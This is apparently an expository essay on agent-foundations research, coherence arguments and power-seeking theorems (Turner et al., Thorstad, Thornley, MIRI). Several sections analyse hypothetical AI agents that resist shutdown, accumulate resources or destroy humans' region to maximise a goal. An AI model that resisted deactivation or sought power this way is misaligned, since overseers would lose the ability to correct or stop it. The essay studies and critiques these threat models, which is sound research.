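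In 2015 Nate Soares published a longer defence on behalf of MIRI, which chose its research topics by asking what it would still be unable to solve if the challenge were far simpler. He makes four claims:

- It is dangerous to build a powerful AI system without understanding why it works.
- Nobody yet knows how to write a beneficial AI program, even for a computer of unlimited power.
- Working out how to solve a problem in principle makes it easier to solve in practice.
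- Researchers in other fields have succeeded with this approach.

Soares illustrates the danger with a circuit that Bird and Layzell produced in 2002. They were trying to make an oscillator using a genetic algorithm, which searches by repeatedly altering the best designs it has found so far. One design used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. It would have stopped working if someone had moved the computer. Simulated tests wouldn't have exposed the fault unless somebody had thought to simulate radio signals.

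In response, one reader proposed more testing, starting with about a hundred AI systems no more capable than children and building on the safest designs. This might catch many faults, but only those that appear under the test conditions.

Soares's claim about beneficial AI rests on a thought experiment. You have a computer the size of Jupiter, and you want it to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible. If a machine gave you a score for your actions, you would know roughly what to do, because a limited version of AIXI would learn which actions score highest. (The machine would have to be indestructible, or the best plan might be to break it open and change the score.)

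Extra speed wouldn't help a computer measure how much diamond exists. The computer receives no diamond score from outside, so it has to look in its own model of the world and count the carbon atoms bonded to four others. AIXI's hypotheses only predict observations, and nobody knew how to find the atoms in them. The computer would also have to keep counting the same thing after it learned that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons.

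The argument is right that any practical solution is also a solution for unlimited computing power, since a program that works on a real computer would also work on a bigger one. But it doesn't follow that people should look for the unlimited solution first, or that they will understand a solution when they have one. Soares imagined asking a programmer from the future how her AI system builds its model of the world. He expected her to explain the method step by step, but allowed that a critic might expect her to say she didn't know, because it was just a big neural network she had trained for a long time. The second answer is much closer to the truth about today's leading systems, which shows that people can get a working program without first removing their confusion. This doesn't refute Soares, who thought that building such systems was dangerous.

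### What Shannon's solution did for chess

Soares and Yudkowsky both rely on the history of chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton, and argued correctly that it had a person hidden inside. He also argued that no machine could play chess. He reasoned that gears can carry out a calculation because each step follows necessarily from the last, but that in chess no move necessarily follows from another, and the opponent can do something unexpected. Poe thought this amounted to a mathematical proof.

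In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfect chess if it had enough time. It uses minimax, working backwards from the end of every possible line of play. On your turn, a position is worth as much as the best position you can move to, and on your opponent's turn, as much as the worst position they can leave you in. The rules end a game after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, so the search is finite. The program doesn't have to predict the opponent's moves, because it computes a reply to each possible one.

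Shannon's description was enough to refute Poe, although another 47 years passed before IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. A program that nobody can run still disproves the claim that no program could do the task.

It also gave later programmers a standard for judging shortcuts. Suppose that after move A your opponent can choose between positions worth 3 and 5 to you, so A is worth 3. Then you find a reply to move B that leaves you with 2. B can't be worth more than 2, so you can ignore the other replies to it. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, always gives the same answer as the full search, and you can't state that fact without defining the full search.

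Shannon's shortcut was to search only a limited number of moves ahead and judge the positions there by counting pieces. Suppose the search stops just after your queen takes a pawn. The count puts you a pawn ahead, but your opponent takes your queen on the next move. A program that counts pieces can therefore lose a game it could have drawn, which perfect minimax never does. The program may still play well, but the theorem about minimax no longer guarantees it.

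One sceptical reader of Yudkowsky doubted that chess was a typical case. With unlimited computing power, you can sort a list by trying every possible order until you find the right one. Twenty names have about 2.4 × 10^18 orders. Merge sort, a standard practical method, divides the list in half, sorts each half in the same way and merges the results. It takes at most 69 comparisons for twenty names. Trying every order is a correct solution, but knowing it doesn't help you discover merge sort. The reader thought Solomonoff induction was wasteful in much the same way.

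A solution that assumes unlimited computing power can leave out everything that matters in practice. Shannon's solution for chess was useful because real chess programs also look ahead at possible replies, and people learned this by writing the programs.

### An ideal cannonball

The other well-known comparison is with space travel. In October 2018 MIRI published a dialogue by Yudkowsky, set in a world that has aeroplanes but no theory of gravity. Beth works at an institute that wants to know how to get a rocket to the Moon. She is studying how to fire a cannonball on a perfectly round Earth with no air so that it circles the planet forever. Alfonso can't see why she spends her time on this.

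Beth doesn't know the answer, but we do. Near the ground, an object falls about 4.9 metres in its first second. If R is the Earth's radius and you travel a distance d, the ground curves away beneath your starting line by about

d² / 2R.

With R at 6,371 kilometres, this comes to 4.9 metres when d is 7.9 kilometres. A ball moving at 7.9 kilometres a second therefore falls as fast as the ground drops away and never lands. Planning a trip to the Moon requires understanding what an orbit is, even though no one would travel there by cannon.

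The cannonball stands for one of MIRI's own problems, which is to describe an agent that has good reason to build a successor with the same goals. Alfonso keeps looking for advice to engineers in Beth's mathematics, and she tells him that the connection is less direct than he assumes. She thinks a rocket's chance of success is currently about zero because nobody understands the basics, so she isn't trying to raise it from 99 to 100 percent.

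Beth also thinks that simple mathematics lets people prove each other wrong. When her colleagues explain why a rocket pointed at the Moon won't get there, an inventor with a complicated flowchart can always reply that *his* rocket will, because his design is too vague for anyone to find a counterexample.

Yudkowsky wasn't the first to make the comparison. In *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory*, an early rocket engineer objects that nobody is going to fire rockets out of cannons. *An extended rocket alignment analogy* accepts that Newton's mechanics would be very useful to someone planning the first trip to the Moon, but adds that there were many other problems to solve. A harsher critic compared MIRI to tenth-century Chinese philosophers working on the safety of Moon rockets from what they knew about fire arrows. A defender said MIRI was more like Chinese mathematicians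 studying calculus and gravity.

The analogy can't settle which of them is right. As another defender admitted, the dialogue explains Yudkowsky's view without arguing that AI is like rocketry. We trust a model of spaceflight that leaves out Earth's air because gravity mostly determines a spacecraft's path, and air is a complication near the ground. For agents, someone would have to show that limited computing power is a similar complication. It may instead be the main influence on how they think.

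### Problems that exist only because resources are limited

Logical uncertainty is the clearest case of a problem that arises because computing power is limited. With unlimited computing power, you could simply compute the 87,653rd digit of pi. That completely solves the unbounded problem, but it doesn't help anyone who has to bet on the digit before the computation finishes.

*Unbounded analysis* warns against this mistake with the example of an agent that decides whether to build a successor by simulating exactly what the successor would do. This works only for successors weaker than the agent, so the simulation removes the difficulty that made the question interesting. Yudkowsky advises stating exactly what is missing and making it a new requirement. In this example, the requirement is that the agent can trust a successor without predicting its behavior in detail.

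He also describes researchers who keep the hard part but hide it behind a symbol. For example, they might define an agent that adds up the effects of its actions on the world, plus a term for any effects that change its own processing or destroy its hardware, without explaining how to compute that term. His test is whether you could write the program if you had an impossibly large computer. He adds that you should be suspicious if the paper was very easy to write.

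*Unbounded analysis* concedes that nobody can run such programs, so mistakes are more likely to go unnoticed.

Logical induction passes Yudkowsky's test while keeping the limit that creates the problem. Theorems arrive slowly and the traders have to be efficient, so only the reasoner gets an enormous amount of computing power. This suggests that keeping the limits the question depends on and dropping the others is a better rule than assuming no limits, though it is difficult to know which limits to keep.

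A commenter on Soares's post thought that MIRI had got this wrong for the diamond problem. With unlimited computing power, a system can replace all its rough models of the world with a single exact one, and must then find the diamonds in that model. A limited system would instead keep several models and use a detailed one only when the extra accuracy was worth the extra computation. Its designers would need to make sure that "diamond" meant the same thing in all of them, which is a different question. The commenter expected machine learning researchers to answer it anyway, because no general AI system could work without an answer.

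Another commenter, Jacob Cannell, suggested that thinking about unlimited computing power can make a problem harder. Soares replied that extra power can't hurt, since you can always leave it unused. He is right that extra power doesn't eliminate any solutions, but Cannell meant that assuming it can make them harder to find. Some video games with worlds of unlimited size run on ordinary computers because the program works out only what the player can see. Someone who began by assuming unlimited power would have no reason to think of this shortcut.

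### Daniel Dewey's doubts

Even a good solution that assumes unlimited computing power is of little use if approximating it removes the properties that made it good. Daniel Dewey raised this objection in 2017, when he led technical AI safety work at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that was funding MIRI. He was assessing MIRI's research on what it called "highly reliable agent design", which tries to describe ideal reasoning and decision-making completely and from first principles.

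Dewey agreed with MIRI on much, including most of its criticisms of AIXI. But he thought it plausible that approximations would lose most of the properties proved about the ideal, as happens when a chess program counts pieces. He said he hadn't gathered evidence on this point. Critch's theorem is now some evidence against his view, though people designed FairBot so that they could prove things about it.

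He also couldn't find a case in which anyone had used a complete description of this kind to predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI was a useful source of inspiration, but he thought this supported a much weaker case than MIRI's. He doubted that describing a neural network as an approximation to Solomonoff induction would help, even if the description was accurate, because it might not explain how the network works or when it fails.

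Dewey gave several rough probabilities, and they are easy to confuse:

- He put about 25 percent on this research being applicable to advanced AI systems.
- He put about 20 percent on it significantly helping people to build aligned AI, supposing that it reached maturity and that researchers did little other work on alignment. This figure also reflects how few AI researchers had become advocates of the work.
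- He put about 10 percent on it being very helpful once you allow for the other research that people would do. He considered this the figure that should guide funding.

The last figure is lower because Dewey was about 75 percent confident that training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of looked more promising than MIRI's approach. A system trained this way might not need a formal theory of good reasoning, since it could learn human rules of thumb and check with people when it was unsure. Dewey called his arguments for this loose and expected parts of his assessment to be wrong. He also thought a 10 percent chance was enough to justify funding some of MIRI's work.

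Soares replied that AIXI was a poor test because it combined ideas AI researchers already had, such as preferring simple hypotheses and searching through possible plans, and so had little to add. He preferred the examples of Shannon, Turing and Bayes. Nobody builds a perfect Bayesian reasoner, but people who design learning systems routinely use probability theory to understand when their methods will work.

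This is a good reply, but it changes what MIRI is promising. Probability theory gave engineers concepts they could use one at a time. Dewey was asking about complete descriptions of an ideal agent, and Soares gave no example of one that had helped anybody repair a real system.

The history is also less tidy than Soares suggests. In the 1970s, AI researchers built "expert systems" from long lists of hand-written rules. Soares says they could have decided that the world was too messy for anything better, and would have been wrong, because Judea Pearl and others later found a principled way to represent uncertain causes and effects. Cannell replied that Pearl's methods quickly replaced expert systems in only a few areas, such as medical diagnosis. He said that hand-written rules lasted for decades in robotics, vision and speech recognition, until neural networks began to displace them.

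Soares listed vision and language as problems that people already knew how to solve by brute force. Practical solutions to both came from training neural networks, not from scaling down AIXI. But he also reports that the founders of Google DeepMind counted Shane Legg's doctoral thesis on this theory among four signs that the time was right to begin work on general AI. So the theory may have influenced when people started, even if it had little to do with what they built.

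### Whether there is an ideal to approximate

Dewey assumed that there was an ideal and worried about the approximations. In 2018 the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo questioned whether a simple ideal exists. He compared momentum with evolutionary fitness. An object's momentum is its mass times its velocity, and physicists can prove things about it. Fitness matters just as much in biology, but no biologist can write a short equation for it in terms of an organism's traits, because it depends on nearly everything about the organism and its surroundings. Ngo called the belief that intelligence is more like momentum than like fitness "realism about rationality", and he thought that his doubts about agent foundations came from doubting this belief.

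One reply was that fitness is a bad example, because biologists define it perfectly well as an expected number of descendants and study it with mathematical models. This is true, but the definition doesn't let you calculate a particular animal's fitness. Ngo could make a similar point about AIXI, whose short definition doesn't help anyone build anything. He had excluded brute-force theories like AIXI from what he meant by a simple and powerful framework.

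A different reader used matrix multiplication to argue that algorithms don't get simpler as they get better, so a reasoner that made excellent use of limited resources might be very messy. The usual method for multiplying two matrices, here square grids of numbers with n rows each, takes n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. If you split larger matrices into quarters and apply his method repeatedly, the number of multiplications grows only as about n^2.81. For matrices with 1,024 rows, it falls from about 1.07 billion to about 282 million. Other, far more complicated methods reduce the exponent to about 2.4. Someone replied that if you only want a method that runs in polynomial time, the usual one is fine and simple enough for a child to learn.

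Both points seem right to me. There may be a simple theory of good-enough reasoning but no simple theory of the best reasoning a given computer can do. Agent foundations would then have a theory to find, but that theory might not describe the systems that companies build by optimising hard for performance.

Some people in the field denied that they were realists in Ngo's sense. One said he didn't believe in a true rationality or a true decision theory. He worked on agent foundations because he was still confused about the things we use those words to describe, and he thought AI safety was fairly hopeless while that confusion lasted. When asked, Abram Demski, who helped develop logical induction, agreed that we can learn more about ideal agents and somewhat agreed that this will help us build AI systems we understand better, but he didn't agree that it will happen in time. His reason for doing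 the work anyway was closer to thinking that current methods of building AI were unlikely to end well.

That defence doesn't need a simple ideal, but it makes the case for the work depend on how bad the alternatives are.

### What the reviewers found in 2016

Open Philanthropy had meanwhile tried to settle the matter by asking experts. In 2016 it asked MIRI for its most noteworthy results from the previous 18 months, preferably by newer staff. MIRI sent five results, four about logical uncertainty and one about how a computer system can reason reliably about computations like its own.

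Four technical advisors (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) reviewed four of the results, with two advisors on each. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student acted as external reviewers. No external reviewer saw the remaining result, logical induction, because MIRI hadn't yet written it up and wanted to keep it confidential. Dewey and Christiano reviewed it after MIRI presented it to them. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the wider research agenda, and everyone on Open Philanthropy's side then met for a day to compare impressions.

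Most of the reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. It concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and, more tentatively, that the agenda had little potential to reduce the risks of advanced AI compared with other research it might fund. The advisors strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000, whereas a grant meant to help it grow as fast as possible would have been about $1.5 million a year.

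MIRI had predicted that the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not it had made progress. If so, their reaction is weak evidence about MIRI's progress. But one reviewer found Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar's paper on self-reference technically impressive. Outsiders could evidently recognise good work in at least one case, which makes their lack of enthusiasm for most of the other work harder to dismiss.

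In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. The main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher whom the field regarded as outstanding. Open Philanthropy said that its advisors' opinions, on balance, still left it sceptical, but that it had become more confident that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". It also worried less that a large grant would look like an endorsement, because it had already made several others in the same area.

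These reviews record what well-informed people thought in 2016 and 2017 about papers that are now a decade old. Since then, Critch's bounded theorem has led to further work, and agent foundations has continued at newer groups such as Dovetail, where Alex Altair works. The advisors' condition about deep learning now looks much more likely. Half of their 20 years have passed, and companies build all the leading AI systems with deep learning.

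### Whether agent foundations needs experiments

The current argument is more about evidence than computing power. Altair wrote in 2025 that people sometimes ask researchers in the field what experiments they plan to do, and that he struggles to see how any would be relevant to his own work. He can't experiment on very powerful agents, because they don't exist and would be too dangerous to create. He thinks researchers already have the information they need about agents but don't understand it.

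He draws a comparison with computer science. He thinks Babbage's contemporaries could have worked out the theory of computation without inventing the transistor. People designed general-purpose programming languages before they had machines to run them, and they have developed much of the theory of quantum computers in the same way.

One critic pointed out that there are already agents to study. People are intelligent and act on goals to some extent, and anyone can run cheap experiments on existing AI models. The critic asked why a theory of agents that doesn't apply to either should be expected to apply to the first very powerful AI systems. Another reader compared agent foundations to string theory, which physicists have trouble testing because it concerns energies they can't reach. On this view, agent foundations is similarly hard to test because it studies idealised superintelligent systems.

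Altair answered that he wants a theory of agency in general, and that it should eventually make testable predictions about current systems. He had only meant that running code wouldn't help with his present work. He said he constantly worries about whether his assumptions match reality, but after more than three years he doesn't yet have a theory to test. This position is more moderate than his essay suggests. It is also hard to evaluate, because a researcher who is about to succeed and one who is on the wrong track could both hold it.

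Other replies proposed a middle way. One reader agreed that the theory of agents might turn out like the theory of computation, but thought it might equally resemble the study of complex systems, where a surprising observation often comes before the theory. For example, biologists measured how much energy animals of different sizes use before anyone could explain the pattern. An animal's energy use grows roughly as its mass to the power ¾, so an animal 10,000 times heavier needs only about 1,000 times as much. Geoffrey West and his colleagues later derived this rule from the mathematics of the networks that carry supplies around the body.

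One researcher predicted that large language models would be fairly good at predicting data drawn from Solomonoff's universal distribution without special training, and reported that they were when tested. He also cited Peter Bloem's finding that training a model on a similar artificial task first improves its predictions of ordinary text. He called the connection very loose, but this is the kind of evidence that Dewey had looked for and not found. However, it concerns how well a model predicts and hasn't helped anyone fix a fault.

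In a reply to Altair's essay, Ngo wrote that he now holds a view very close to the realism about rationality he criticised in 2018, and that people should treat sociology and ethics much more like physics. He agreed with another commenter that a rich study of thinking already exists, including Turing on computation, Darwin on evolution and Chomsky on grammar, though he would call it the study of intelligent agency and add game theory. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, he says he believes that the principles of agency are the same at every scale, so evidence from economics, sociology and politics can improve technical work on alignment. If he is right, researchers already have plenty of agents to observe, and the lack of a superintelligent one is a weaker excuse for avoiding data.

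The 2026 work on FairBot included a computer check of its proofs, but this is a limited test because it can't show whether a definition suits real agents. Altair's critic thought this was the most important thing to find out, because people and AI models behave like ideal agents in some ways and not in others. He asked whether Altair could say, without new data, what *coherence arguments* prove about behaviour. People use these arguments to claim that any sensible agent must act as if it were maximising a utility function.

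## Coherence and power-seeking theorems and the premises they leave out

Coherence arguments start from a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1947. The theorem involves no uncomputable object and applies without taking a limit. People disagree about it because of a premise they add when they apply it to AI systems. The same is true of more recent theorems about whether agents seek power. Like the hidden lemmas in Cauchy's proof of Euler's formula, these premises are easy to miss because they seem too obvious to state.

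### Four axioms about preferences

The 1947 theorem is about choices between lotteries. A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each, such as a 50 percent chance of a car and a 50 percent chance of a bicycle. Von Neumann and Morgenstern assume four axioms about an agent's preferences:

- *Completeness*: given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
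- *Transitivity*: if it likes L at least as much as M, and M at least as much as N, then it likes L at least as much as N.
- *Continuity*: if it prefers L to M and M to N, then some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M.
- *Independence*: if you mix L and M with the same chance of a third lottery, the agent's preference between them doesn't change.

They prove that an agent's preferences obey these axioms exactly when there is a utility function u such that the agent likes L at least as much as M if and only if

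Σ L(x) u(x) ≥ Σ M(x) u(x),

where L(x) is the probability of outcome x in lottery L. The agent therefore chooses as if it were maximising average utility, whether or not it calculates anything.

You can find the utilities by asking the agent what it prefers. Suppose the car is the best outcome, with a utility of 1, and getting nothing is the worst, with a utility of 0. By continuity, some chance of the car is as good as the bicycle. If that chance is 30 percent, the bicycle's utility is 0.3. By independence, you can replace the bicycle with a 30 percent chance of the car in a coin toss between the car and the bicycle. The coin toss is therefore as good as a 65 percent chance of the car, which matches its average utility of 0.65.

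This doesn't imply that any real agent obeys the axioms. The usual argument that capable agents will obey them is that agents that don't would lose money. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, which breaks transitivity. Whichever it has, it will pay a cent to swap it for the one it prefers. After three swaps it is back where it started and three cents poorer. Philosophers call this a *money pump*. In 2008 the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that a system able to improve itself would want to remove such weaknesses, and Yudkowsky has argued along similar lines. The informal claim is that sufficiently capable agents will act as expected-utility maximisers.

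### Any behaviour maximises something

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2018 that this claim rules nothing out until somebody restricts what counts as an outcome. Imagine a robot that only twitches. Treat the complete history of its actions and observations as the outcome, and let

u(history) = 1 if every action in it is the one the robot would take, and 0 otherwise.

The robot gets a utility of 1 every time, which is the maximum, so it is an expected-utility maximiser. The same construction works for any fixed way of behaving, including paying cents in a circle forever. (Every policy turned out to be Pareto optimal in AIXI's theory for a similar reason.)

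So we can't infer from the theorem that a capable agent will have anything we would recognise as a goal, or that it will collect resources. Shah's construction also weakens the money pump argument. Someone who pays to swap three paintings in a circle may enjoy the change. She has wasted her money only if she cares solely about which painting she ends up with.

A common reply is that companies build AI systems to achieve results, such as a working program or a cured patient, so a utility function that rewards twitching isn't a concern. Shah agreed that people have reasons to build systems with goals. But he seems right that the conclusion then comes from what people want to build, and that the theorem adds little to it. For example, if the only outcomes are how much money the agent has at the end of the day, the axioms exclude some behaviour, but the restriction to money is an assumption about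 the agent.

### Preferences with gaps

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected to the completeness axiom in 2023. He argued that no theorem shows that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid exploitation, because an agent can leave some options unranked and still avoid it.

Let A be a job in Paris, B a job in Tokyo, and A-minus the Paris job with a salary one dollar lower. The agent prefers A to A-minus, but it has no preference between A and B, or between A-minus and B. This differs from indifference, because an agent that was indifferent between A and B would prefer B to A-minus. Many people lack a preference in this way between very different careers.

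An agent like this looks easy to exploit. Suppose it has A, and someone offers B in exchange. The agent has no preference between the two, so it accepts. The same person then offers A-minus for B, and the agent accepts again. It now has A-minus, though it could have kept A.

Thornley's remedy is a rule against choosing any option the agent likes less than one it has already turned down. An agent that has given up A for B then refuses A-minus, because it prefers A. It keeps B, which it does not consider worse than A. An agent that started with B and was never offered A could still accept A-minus. Under this rule, the agent's response to an offer depends on what it has turned down before, but its preferences still have gaps. If it can foresee which offers might come, it can also avoid situations in which every remaining option is worse than something it rejected.

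John Wentworth and David Lorell replied, also in 2023, that such an agent would have a reason to fill the gaps. They picture it as a committee that prefers one option to another only if all its members do. Suppose there are two members, and that next week somebody will offer the committee one of two trades, with equal probability. One trade is worth +5 to the first member and −1 to the second, and the other trade is the reverse. Whichever trade comes up, one member objects, so the committee may turn it down. But if the members agree now to accept either trade, each of them can expect

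½ × 5 − ½ × 1 = 2.

Both members gain, so the agent prefers to commit itself. From then on, it evaluates these trades as if it were adding up the two members' utilities. An agent that does this for every choice has complete preferences.

This is a good argument about agents in that position, but it requires the agent to foresee both trades and be able to bind itself, and the bargain fills only the preference gaps that the trades involve. How long gaps last matters to Thornley because he hopes people can build agents with no preference between shutting down early and late, which would have no reason to spend resources to prevent shutdown. The design would fail if such an agent's own bargains filled that gap.

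To get from the 1947 theorem to the claim about capable agents, someone has to add a premise like this:

*Capable agents will have complete preferences about what happens in the world, and not only about their own actions, and they will avoid any series of choices that is a sure loss by those preferences.*

Someone could test part of the premise by fitting a utility function to some of an agent's choices and checking whether it predicts choices in unfamiliar situations better than a list of the agent's habits does. They could look for gaps in the agent's preferences by finding a pair of options from which it does not always choose the same one, then adding a dollar to one of them. An indifferent agent will then always choose the option with the added dollar, but an agent with a gap may still choose either. The premise would gain support if gaps became rarer as agents became more capable,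 especially in agents whose designers had tried to preserve the gaps.

### Eighteen orderings out of twenty-four

The power-seeking theorems take it for granted that an agent has a goal, and compare what it would do under many different goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, use the language of reinforcement learning, in which an agent moves between states and each state gives it a reward. (They published an expanded version in 2021, and most of the later discussion is about that one.)

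Suppose an agent is standing in a corridor with one room on the left, where it shuts down, and three other rooms on the right. Once it enters a room, it can never leave. Each room gives a fixed reward at every step, and the agent's only objective is its long-run average reward, so only the room it ends up in matters.

The rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to the four rooms in 24 ways. The agent goes left only if the 4 is on the left, which happens in 6 of them because the other three rewards can go in any order. It goes right in the other 18.

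Turner and colleagues' phrase "most reward functions" refers to a count of this kind. Take any reward function and list every different one you can get by giving the same rewards to different states. This list is the *orbit* of the reward function. Going right is optimal for most reward functions if, in *every*, orbit,

(number for which right is better) ≥ (number for which left is better).

For example, if one room has a reward of 1 and the others have a reward of 0, the orbit has four members, and going right is better for three of them. If every room has the same reward, the orbit has one member, and neither direction is better.

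This definition doesn't depend on how likely any reward function is. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people may be more likely to specify some members of an orbit than others. Suppose designers want the agent to shut down, and 99 times out of 100 they succeed in giving the highest reward to the room on the left. The agent will then go left 99 times out of 100, and the theorem will still be true.

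They also define power, as an agent's average ability to achieve a range of goals. The power of a state s is

((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here V is the most total reward the agent can get starting from s, R(s) is the reward for being in s, and E averages over reward functions. The number γ, which is below 1, determines how much later rewards count. Suppose each room's reward is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. As γ approaches 1, the agent's power approaches the average reward of the best room it can still reach. This limit is 1/2 if the agent has gone left and 3/4 if it has gone right.

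The general theorems apply when the options in one direction contain a *copy* of the options in the other, which means that swapping states in pairs can turn every option in the second direction into an option in the first. In Pac-Man, for instance, moving towards a nearby ghost ends the game, while staying alive leaves thousands of possible endings. So most reward functions favour staying alive, including those that are nothing like the game's usual score.

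Turner and colleagues infer that agents that maximise average reward "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible". They then conjecture that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. They don't claim to have proved that superintelligent AI systems will seek power.

### When power is out of the way

The original 2019 version of the paper encouraged the stronger reading that agents head for whichever states give them the most power. Shah and Vanessa Kosoy pointed out the problem with this reading, and Turner retracted it in *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*. He didn't know of an error in any of the proofs, but one of the relationships he had proved was "a bit tautological", because both sides of the equation depended on the same quantity.

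An option that gives you more power can still be the worse choice for most goals, as an example from Shah shows. You can go to college and then choose between two careers, or go to a trade school that leads to a third. You can also go to college after trade school, so trade school leaves all three careers open, while going straight to college leaves two. If rewards are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, your power is 3/4 after choosing trade school and 2/3 after choosing college. But the best of the three careers is one of the college ones two times in three, and in those cases going straight to college is better. An appendix to the 2021 version proves the same result for a small environment with this structure.

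Another appendix gives a different reason for caution. Turner and colleagues' main definition of power assumes an agent that always finds the best series of actions, and real agents don't. Some series of actions would end with you holding the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that you have the power to win the lottery.

Critics on internet forums complained that the conditions of the theorems are more restrictive than readers realised. One of them estimated that you have to understand about 20 definitions, each building on the others, to know what the theorems prove. He listed several kinds of environment where they may not apply:

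- In some environments you can undo a move. If the agent can go right, come back and then go left, its first move doesn't determine where it ends up.
- Some environments contain loops. Suppose the agent has to alternate forever between two rooms on the left, but can stay in any one of three on the right. No swap turns a pair of rooms into a single room, so the right doesn't contain a copy of the left.
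- In many environments, chance affects what happens. Turner and colleagues state their theorems for such environments too, but they concede that irregular probabilities can make it hard to find an exact copy.

These criticisms limit where the theorems apply, but they don't show that agents in other environments behave differently. In the example with the loop, the highest of the five rewards is on the right in three-fifths of the arrangements. Going right is then at least as good as going left, because an average of two rewards can't exceed the highest. So going right is still optimal in more arrangements than going left, but proving this takes a separate argument.

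The tendency disappears if agents care about their own actions, as Shah's twitching robot does. Suppose an agent presses left or right three times, and pressing left first shuts it down, so that its later presses have no effect. Four of the eight possible sequences begin with left. If the agent's utility can depend on the whole sequence, a sequence that begins with left ranks first in exactly half of all the possible orderings of the eight. The count favours staying alive only if we assume that the agent's goals are about where it ends up.

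### Three claims about power

The philosopher David Thorstad has written two papers about how much such theorems support the fear that AI systems will take control from humanity, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). That fear usually depends on what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called *instrumental convergence*. Some things, such as money or staying alive, help with so many different goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad distinguishes three claims:

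- *Goal Realization*: there are things that would improve an agent's chances of achieving its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: they would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose power.

Each claim is harder to establish than the one before. To get from Goal Realization to Goal Pursuit, you need to know what else an agent cares about. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit also requires a degree of ambition that is rare among people. Most people want some money, but few rob banks and almost none try to rule the world.

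Thorstad holds that Turner and colleagues' theorems support the argument only as far as Goal Pursuit, and only for keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. The rest of the argument depends on their conjecture about resources. Power in their sense is only being well placed to achieve one's goals, so an agent that wants only to save the whales will seek power too. In the corridor example, the agent might make tea, save whales and cure diseases in the rooms on the right, and the count doesn't imply that any of those rooms is bad for people.

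Keeping options open also does not necessarily mean removing humans. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that an agent that disempowered people might lose options because it would have fewer agents to interact with.

An older theorem, from 2015 by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, has a similar gap. Their universe is made of regions, each containing bits. An agent gains a unit of energy by destroying a 1, and can use a unit to turn a 0 into a 1. The agent tries to maximize the total number of 1s, with each 1 counted by its region's weight. Suppose the region where humans live has a weight of 1 and another region has a weight of 2. Destroying a 1 in the human region lowers the agent's total by 1 but provides the energy to raise it by 2 elsewhere, so the agent destroys the human region's 1s. If the human region has a weight of 5, the agent destroys the other region's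 1s instead and fills the human region with 1s. Thorstad objects that the designers choose the weights and could easily make the human one large. Benson-Tilsen and Soares have a partial answer, that people don't want their region filled with 1s. But this answer relies on a separate claim that their theorem doesn't establish, that what people want is too complicated for the agent's goals to match.

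### Counting sheep

Thorstad's most striking objection is about how to count states. He replaces the shutdown room with Dreamland, a large set of connected rooms that the agent can never leave and where it only counts sheep. With four Dreamland rooms on the left and three ordinary rooms on the right, the highest reward is on the left in 4/7 of the orderings. With thirty Dreamland rooms, the fraction rises to 10/11. By Turner and colleagues' reasoning, most agents would then go to Dreamland and stay there.

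If we accept this conclusion, the danger is easy to remove, because we could make most agents harmless by telling them about Dreamland. Alternatively, we could say that a sensible agent would see that all the sheep rooms are much the same and value them alike. Thorstad finds this reasonable, but it means that the number of rooms doesn't matter, and the case for avoiding shutdown depended on shutdown being one state among many. This is a real weakness in the case, because the number of states depends on how someone chooses to divide up the world.

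He also questions why we should care about rearranged rewards at all. Suppose he can help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and he values these at 1, −100, −150 and −500. In 18 of the 24 ways to rearrange these numbers, the same count as in the corridor, he would prefer to commit a crime. But nobody concludes that he is lucky not to be a criminal, because his upbringing could not easily have given him those other values. An agent acts on the values it has, so the other members of the orbit are relevant only if its training might well have produced them.

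Thorstad calls this problem *designer neutrality*. We want to know what will happen given the choices designers actually make, and the theorems assume almost nothing about those choices. Turner and colleagues concede that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. They may be right, but their theorems don't show how hard that is. Thorstad's example isn't decisive either, because it relies on our long experience that an ordinary upbringing rarely produces murderers, and we have no comparable experience of training superintelligent systems.

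### Agents that people can redirect

The best defence of the counting approach is that it doesn't require perfect agents. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) call a decision-making procedure *retargetable* if you can redirect it from some outcomes to others by changing its settings, such as its reward function.

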